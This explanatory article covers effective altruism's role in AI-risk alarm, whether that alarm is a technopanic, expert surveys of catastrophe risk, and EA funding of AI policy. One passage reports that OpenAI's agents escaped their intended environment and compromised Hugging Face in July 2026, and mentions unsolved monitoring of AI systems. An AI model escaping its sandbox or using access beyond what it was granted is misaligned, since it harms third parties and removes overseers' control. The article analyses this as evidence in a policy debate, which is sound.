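# Fear of AI, effective altruism and the making of AI law

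## What is the dispute about fear, effective altruism and AI law?

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and legislators have begun to write laws to address that danger. Many of the groups that issue these warnings take money from donors with links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Critics say that a small, well-financed circle has talked governments into a panic. Defenders reply that the danger is real and that the public became worried independently. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were denouncing the movement by name, as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

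### A movement about giving

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, decided in 2009 to give much of his income to the charities that would do the most with it. Several friends wanted to do the same. That November, Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to the group's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year, with pledges worth $21 million. By 2025 it had 10,797 members, who had given more than $307 million.

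The founders of effective altruism wanted donors to compare charities by results. In an invented example, if one programme prevents a death for every $5,000 and another for every $50,000, a gift to the first prevents ten times as many deaths as the same gift to the second.

The name came later, on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted for it, MacAskill recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. Giving What We Can and a careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, needed an umbrella organisation and called it the Centre for Effective Altruism. By then their circle was merging with others. One had grown up around the charity evaluator GiveWell, the parent of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Another had been thinking about extinction and machine intelligence for years. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *effective altruism*, it included the Singularity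 Institute, which studied the safety of AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the discussion forum LessWrong. AI was therefore among the movement's interests almost from the start, a decade before ChatGPT.

Effective altruists have never agreed on a single cause. In the 2022 *EA Survey* and its 2023 supplement, respondents rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind. Those who ranked long-term causes above near-term ones tended to be more engaged in the movement, and were more often male, white and young.

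Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* is the usual source for the effective altruism movement's demographics. Forlini reports that 68.8 percent of respondents were male and 75 percent white, their average age was 32.4, and about 70 percent leaned left. Ballan notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 1,850 people answered the survey's questions on causes. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures describe the movement only roughly. They give some support to the complaint that a narrow, highly educated group is setting priorities for everyone else, but they are not evidence of whether that group is right about AI.

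### Why longtermists put AI first

Some members moved from asking which gift helps most today to asking which action helps most over the whole of the future. Their answer was longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, define the word more loosely, as the view that a person in the far future deserves the same moral weight as a person alive now. That is really only the opening premise, and one can accept it without going any further. The full argument for working on AI runs roughly as follows:

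1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today.
3. Extinction would deprive all of them of life, and for good, whereas most other disasters leave survivors who can rebuild.
4. So even a small cut in the chance of extinction does more expected good than almost anything else.
5. Advanced AI is among the likelier causes of extinction this century, because engineers may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them.
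6. Few people work on the problem, so an extra researcher or dollar goes further there than in a crowded field.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on step 4. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century and that humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries, which makes 100 trillion future lives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a health programme that saves a million people for certain. If the project lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, the expected gain falls to 100 lives. A donor could not find out by experiment which probability is right. Some philosophers also reject step 3, arguing that people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything.

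A person can fear AI without being a longtermist. Someone who thinks AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive now should expect 80 million deaths, which is alarming without any theory about future generations. Refuting longtermism would therefore not refute most of the warnings about AI. Critics have not always separated the two. When the first big open letter on AI appeared in 2023, a caption in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* described longtermists as people who think humans must do whatever it takes to reach a techno-utopia. This description conveys how much longtermists think is at stake but omits the caution that steps 3 to 5 recommend.

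### The camps, and the people who cross between them

Writers on AI policy often sort its participants into three camps. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, uses the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's division into accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use a similar division and compare one manifesto from each camp. An account of American lawmaking also needs a fourth camp, the national-security advocates.

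People in AI safety worry most about loss of control and mass catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose a manifesto from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent this camp. MIRI's staff argue that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, deliberately or as a side effect, and they want an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate work on such systems. Tran lists the camp's more ordinary demands, including licences for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and compulsory audits before release.

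AI ethics researchers study harm that AI already does, through biased decisions, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the power of large companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as an example. Its researchers want marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be free to refuse a harmful system even if engineers could build it. This side typically proposes bias audits in hiring and antitrust action against the largest firms.

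Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to a factual disagreement over whether developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think they will, while ethics researchers put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. If this is the main disagreement, it explains much of the mutual suspicion, since anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will wonder why intelligent people keep talking about it. The two camps also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to add up the interests of everyone, including future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. But both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policies.

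Opponents of regulation on grounds of innovation think that going slow is the costlier mistake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, puts the trade-off more starkly than most: if advanced AI lowers mortality, he argues, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

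National-security advocates see AI as a contest, above all with China, but they disagree about what policies it calls for. Forlini reports that the Trump administration treats the contest as a reason not to regulate AI. But in September 2026 Sarah Heck, the public policy chief of the AI company Anthropic, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and also to require tests of frontier models at home, with the power to stop unsafe ones.

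Heck is not the only person whose position straddles two camps, and these people did not need a common philosophy to end up on the same side of a bill. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, helped to organise opposition to a federal moratorium that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, which he called a giveaway to Silicon Valley. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, but praised its milder successor, SB 53. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate best known in this debate for his work on automation and jobs, has signed two of the open letters about runaway AI.

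### Four public warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, organised the first of the large appeals, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also called for new regulators, audits, liability for harm and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

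The letter was less focused on extinction than its reputation suggests. It raised propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control of civilisation, and its first citation was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a landmark AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Other researchers still objected that it gave speculative risks too much attention. Staff at the Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they also cared about bias, labour and concentrated economic power, and acknowledged that they might be wrong about how soon more general AI would arrive. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", they suggested using the amount of training computation as a proxy. The laboratories did not pause, but later AI laws use the same measure.

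On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't ask for any particular law or limit, which probably helps to explain who was willing to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed.

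On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made another demand, this time with no end date. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Prince Harry signed too.

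Nobody organised the fourth warning as they had the earlier ones. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at his company, had left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei asked other companies to join Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the access that employees have. He wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian ones, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the pace should slow, Isaac (2026) wrote in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for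 Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

Amodei had changed his emphasis within months. In January he had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he had also criticised AI "doomerism" while warning of serious risks himself.

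### Five claims that are easy to run together

Critics of the alarm about AI make several charges, often together: that it is exaggerated, that EA money produced it, that it shaped the law, that it hides present harms and that it serves large companies. Each charge can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the alarm about AI is exaggerated depends on what the systems can do, how they behave and how well anyone can control them. Who paid for the warnings is a separate, historical question, and answering it doesn't show how great the danger is. Rinehart had about a dozen meetings with AI safety advocates in the year to August 2024 and found that fear of existential risk motivated nearly all the advocates. That finding doesn't show whether grants and fellowships made them afraid or gave policy jobs to people who already were.

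Influence on the law is a separate matter, because a prominent warning can have little effect on a statute. The 2023 signatories did not get a moratorium, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Tran reads SB 53 as a compromise that combines concern about existential risk with whistleblower protection and public computing. AI statutes also usually cover catastrophic risk, which they define by a number of casualties or an amount of damage far short of extinction. One has to read the clauses to see which fear, if any, led to a given duty.

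The charge that fear of AI distracts from present harms is about where attention and money go, so proof that the danger is real would not refute it. A real danger could still take news coverage and research funding away from present harms, while fear of an imaginary one could bring them new attention by getting legislators interested in AI in the first place.

Whether AI companies benefit from fear is also a separate question from whether the danger is real. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction can help AI firms by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and possibly leading to rules that small competitors cannot afford. When Amodei's essay appeared, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Even if he is right, the agents that Amodei described could still be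 dangerous, and a law that entrenches Anthropic could still prevent a disaster.

The claims do bear on one another as evidence. If a chief executive profits from alarm about AI, his warnings should count for less, and it makes sense to look for witnesses who don't gain from that alarm. Reassurances from executives who call the danger overblown while selling the product should also count for less.

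## What is a technopanic, and does alarm about AI count as one?

A technopanic is a moral panic about a technology. In a moral panic, people treat a group or practice as a greater threat to society than the harm it does justifies. Critics use the word "technopanic" for fears they have already judged excessive. Whether alarm about AI counts as a technopanic depends partly on what sociologists mean by a panic and partly on how dangerous AI is.

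### From seaside brawls to computers

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the public reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and rockers, in the mid-1960s. Cohen didn't deny that the fights took place, but he thought they differed little from the brawls other young people had been having for years at seaside resorts and after football matches. The reaction was new. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, predicted worse and made the two groups into symbols of disorder, or "folk devils". Editors, bishops and politicians condemned them, and experts offered diagnoses and remedies. Cohen added that the public forgets some of these episodes, while others leave lasting changes in the law.

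Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), replaced Cohen's sequence of events with five criteria:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about what some group does, and the worry shows in polls, news coverage or lobbying.
- **Hostility:** they come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society, or at least some large segment of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
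- **Disproportion:** the concern exceeds what the actual harm would warrant.
- **Volatility:** the panic flares up suddenly and dies down as fast.

A panic differs from a sensible reaction to an emergency only in being out of proportion to the threat. People in a city with cholera also worry, agree about the threat and may well turn on whoever contaminated the water, and their alarm fades once the water is clean. Goode and Ben-Yehuda therefore wrote that the whole concept rests on disproportion.

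The media scholar Alice Marwick applied the idea to technology in a 2008 essay on fears about sexual predators on the social network MySpace. In her account, a technopanic concerns a new medium, treats young people's use of it as a sickness, and leads to attempts to control either young people or the companies that supply them. Her other examples were hacking, file-sharing and violent video games. Alarm about runaway AI would hardly qualify under this definition, since few of the people who raise it are focused on young people.

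Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, widened the term while arguing against precautionary regulation. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defined a technopanic as an intense reaction from the public, politicians and academics when a medium or technology arrives, or to its use, "especially by the young". Thierer allowed that some panics concern other values, such as privacy or security. When he and two colleagues wrote about AI in 2024, they quoted his definition but left out the phrase about the young.

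Read literally, the wider definition also covers justified alarm, because a response can be intense without being excessive. Thierer addresses this with the idea of threat inflation, which he calls the rhetorical device most crucial to all technopanics. He takes the idea from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who were writing about American foreign policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They used it to mean an attempt by elites to raise more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer's own examples include talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" in debates on cybersecurity. To prove threat inflation, a critic needs a disinterested analysis to compare with the rhetoric.

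### When is an appeal to fear a fallacy?

Inflated threats do their work inside arguments, and Thierer borrows the philosopher Douglas Walton's outline of an appeal to fear. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Here is a situation that you fear.
2. If you do A, that situation will come about.
3. So you should not do A.

Thierer's main example is the campaign against violent video games. Its supporters say that playing such games makes children commit aggressive acts later, so adults should keep the games from them. He finds four weaknesses in this argument. Researchers dispute whether the games cause violence, and people easily mistake what came before an act for its cause. Upbringing, friends and mental health also affect how a child behaves. Children differ, and many watch violence without harm. Even if games do harm some children, parents can filter them or discuss them with their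 children, so a ban doesn't follow.

From examples like this one, Thierer concludes that appeals to fear in technology policy are logical fallacies or rest on myths, but an appeal to fear is a fallacy only when one of its premises, stated or unstated, fails. A doctor who tells a patient with a severe penicillin allergy to avoid penicillin because it could kill her is using Walton's form exactly, and the advice is sound because both premises are true. Thierer's point about filters and conversations shows that the form usually also depends on an unstated premise, that no milder step would prevent the harm with fewer drawbacks. Each of his four objections is an objection to one of these three premises.

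Arguments for regulating AI can go through the same test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains one of the more ambitious, which in Walton's form runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI that does not share human goals could cause human extinction.
2. If companies and governments go on racing to build one, there is a serious chance that this will happen.
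3. Only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments can stop the race.
4. So governments should agree to stop it.

Almost nobody disputes that extinction would be dreadful, but the second premise is much weaker. The proposal supports it with expert opinion, such as Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance of something going very wrong on the scale of civilisation. These are beliefs about catastrophe, which is a wider category than extinction, and expert opinion is a poor substitute for a record of cases. Campaigners against video games could at least count crimes and players, whereas nobody has yet observed a superhuman AI with the wrong goals.

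In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The episode supports a smaller part of the premise by showing that a leading company can lose control of its agents for a time. It doesn't show that a more capable agent would try to kill people, or that it would succeed.

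The third premise is also open to doubt. Someone who accepts the danger might think that licences, audits and tests before release would reduce it enough, with fewer drawbacks than a worldwide halt. As in the longtermist argument, the measures that the danger justifies depend on how probable it is. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is harder to test than this argument, because it names no action that would cause or prevent extinction.

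### Who says that alarm about AI is a panic?

Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more protest have both called alarm about AI a technopanic. In the first group, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) begin *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* by conceding that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI have argued calmly. They object to rhetoric meant to terrify people into extreme measures, and they blame the press for much of it. They say coverage of chatbots moved from copyright and cheating at school to stranger matters in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By June, Time had a cover on "THE END OF HUMANITY".

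Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors list four signs of panic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines
- calls for sweeping controls, perhaps including surveillance of research or a global government
- a tendency to ignore the costs of such proposals

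Some of their examples fit well. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war in the *Dune* novels that destroys almost all computers. Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Other examples fit less well. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it would be competent and have the wrong goals, and he denied that it would have to turn evil like a robot in a film. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones. He may be mistaken, but to show that, a critic would have to answer his argument about selection, whatever the tone of his essay.

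Calls for sweeping controls are a particularly poor sign of panic, because a person with excellent reasons to expect extinction would make them too. They are evidence of panic only to a reader who already knows that the danger is small. Ignoring the downsides of such controls is better evidence, but even the most extreme author in the collection does not clearly do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and accept some risk of nuclear war. Readers may find this trade-off appalling, but he states it openly. Because Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose notable cases of extreme rhetoric, we can't infer from their collection how common such rhetoric is.

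The charge from the other side came in November 2026. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) sympathise with people who protest against data centres, job losses and surveillance, but still see a moral panic, which they find odd for two reasons. First, in Cohen's model outsiders such as bishops and editors condemn a group, whereas the main people warning of AI catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build AI. Second, the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product rather than the usual marginal group of people. Like Bristow and colleagues, Luccioni and LaCroix think such warnings help the companies by making their products sound powerful.

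They are right that the industry is now among the loudest sources of alarm. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had called for an international framework that could slow frontier AI down. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, came close to Walton's form in one sentence, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

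But the companies' leaders joined an alarm that others had raised. Non-profit groups organised the open letters of 2023, and academic researchers were already reporting substantial fears in 2016. In Goode and Ben-Yehuda's elite-engineered model of panics, an elite stirs up fear of a threat that it knows to be exaggerated. It is hard to show that AI executives know their warnings to be exaggerated. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, which would be a costly step if the alarm were only advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix regard talk of "rogue" agents in that case as an excuse, because it presents a company's security failure as a quirk of its software. They may be right about the excuse, but the agents did break out. They also call the superhuman system fictional, which assumes the point that the people they criticise dispute.

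### Four criteria that need no estimate of the danger

Alarm about AI meets the criterion of concern. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

There is hostility too, though it is hard to tell who its target is. Luccioni and LaCroix describe students who boo any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies, activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Protesters' placards show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on water use. If the folk devils are the AI companies, they look stronger and better organised than Goode and Ben-Yehuda expected. The hostility criterion fits the protests better than the warnings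 of extinction, because many of the people who give those warnings work for AI companies, and their petitions ask for coordination without calling for anyone to be punished.

Whether there is a consensus about AI depends on what people are supposed to agree about. There is wide agreement that AI needs restraint. About eight in ten Americans told pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. There is no similar agreement that AI is likely to kill everyone, and people can want slower development for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs.

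Alarm about AI meets the criterion of volatility least well. The warnings have come in waves, often after a new model or an incident, but they were stronger than ever more than three years after the first big open letter. Researchers' opinions have been steadier. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent in 2016, and at 5 percent or more in 2022 and 2023. This conclusion is provisional, because the alarm could still collapse next year.

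### Out of proportion to what?

Alarm counts as a technopanic only if it is out of proportion to the danger. Cohen could compare the mods and rockers' fights with earlier brawls, and Thierer could point to falling youth crime in the years when video games spread. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to consult, and the two sides disagree about how large the danger is. Whether someone calls the alarm "panic" or "prudence" therefore depends on how large they already assume the danger to be. Surveys of experts come closest to an independent estimate.

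#### What AI researchers believe

The best-known estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, which implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

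Only 15 percent of those invited took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5 percent. Her replies make it unlikely that committed safety campaigners produced the result.

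Less carefully chosen audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to almost the same question before anyone spoke.

Grace's *FAQ* concedes several other weaknesses that are harder to fix. Researchers' forecasts change with the wording of a question. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone survives, so 5 percent is not an estimate of extinction alone. In another team's 2023 study, one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally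 write 0 or 1 percent than 5.

A University College London survey asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam wrote that only 3 percent named existential risk, while malicious use came first with 11 percent. This is compatible with the findings above, because a researcher can think extinction 5 percent likely and still worry most about fraud or false news, which are certain to happen. Together, the results suggest that many researchers take extinction seriously without giving it much attention. The London survey also had a lower response rate, about 4 percent according to Grace.

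#### What forecasters expect

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that they collect precise forecasts every month, so that events can prove them right or wrong. In May and June 2026 they asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI improves:

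| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about the pace of progress. A monthly panel can check forecasts about next year's models soon enough for them to be useful, which is impossible with forecasts for 2100.

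MIT's researchers obtained higher numbers using a looser definition of catastrophe. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent, but they surely overlap, which lowers the figure. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A newspaper that reported both the MIT and forecasting-panel results as chances of "catastrophe" would be comparing very different events.

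#### What the numbers can settle

Some critics reject all such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls an expert's probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign". She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge of extinction. (Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.) She also notes that estimates in a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants ranged from zero to about 75 percent. Her case against false precision is strong, but if nobody can estimate the danger, then nobody can show that the alarm exceeds it, and the charge of moral panic lacks evidence too. Grace argues similarly that a government that rushes or restrains a technology is relying on a guess about the future, even if nobody writes the guess down.

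The disinterested analyst that Cramer and Thrall's definition calls for is also hard to find. AI researchers depend on the field's success, safety researchers on its dangers, and company executives on both. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist whose usual worry was climate change, comes closer than most to being disinterested. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute on the mathematics of AI safety because he didn't really know how worried he ought to be.

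On present evidence, therefore, nobody can show that alarm about AI as a whole is a technopanic, but single claims are easier to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave only a 5 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, assuming rapid progress. By that standard the Anthropic researcher's figure is much too high. However, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, supported the warning and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

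The public considers smaller AI disasters less likely than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of past predictions) said 70 percent, and members of the public said 35 percent.

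## How do money and people linked to effective altruism reach AI policy?

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has given to all its causes, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Their foundation, Good Ventures, makes many of the grants on the advice of Coefficient's staff. The money reaches AI policy through grants to research and advocacy groups, support for think tanks, and fellowships that place staff in government. People who have worked for these organizations also advise officials directly. Critics and defenders agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much this changes what governments do.

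### A model from the end of the Cold War

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from about the end of 2020, explains what the foundation's staff hoped to achieve and opens with a story about nuclear weapons. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that Soviet warheads would go astray. Ash Carter, later the US defence secretary, wrote its report with several colleagues, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled its "astounding effect". After one briefing Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

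Open Philanthropy's staff conceded that they might never fund anything so effective, and that they often could not tell which policies to support. Tighter rules in America and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. So they funded research, training and advice to governments, and funded advocacy only for measures they had come to think would help.

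Recipients of Open Philanthropy's money included the Center for a New American Security, the RAND Corporation and the Wilson Center, all older than the foundation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University depended on the foundation much more, receiving $97 million from it between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the foundation rapidly increased its spending on policy, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

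The Nunn and Lugar case also shows the difference between access, agreement, influence on a text, and control, which reporting on effective altruism tends to confuse. Carnegie's president gave Carter access. The senators and their aides already agreed with Carter, as they were working on a similar scheme before they met him. Carter influenced the text by helping to write it. But nobody has suggested that Carnegie controlled the two senators, who could have met Carter and done nothing.

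| Claim | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone whom the funder supports works for an official or can get a meeting | Payrolls, diaries, lists of placements |
| Agreement | The funder and the official want the same policy | Public statements, with dates that show who held the view first |
| Influence on a text | A bill or order would read differently without the funded person | Drafts, emails, or testimony from the people who wrote it |
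| Control | The funder can make an official act against the official's own judgement | Instructions, conditions on a grant, or a dispute that the funder won |

Access is the easiest of the four to document, and most of the evidence about Washington concerns access.

### Counting the money

Published totals differ mainly because they count different things. Campos and Schiff cover Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2023, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* covers the years since. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest posted on the effective altruists' own forum, lists eleven funders and relies partly on guesses. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, gives the largest figure for a completed year.

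| Sum | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 million | Up to 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce extreme risks from AI | Campos and Schiff |
| $168 million | 2024 | Coefficient's technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | 2025 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | The same | Coefficient Giving |
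| About $550 million | 2025 | The sum of the listed funders' AI safety grants, with some double counting | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| $1.25 billion | 2025 | Money from six grantmakers "aligned" with effective altruism | Pirate Wires |

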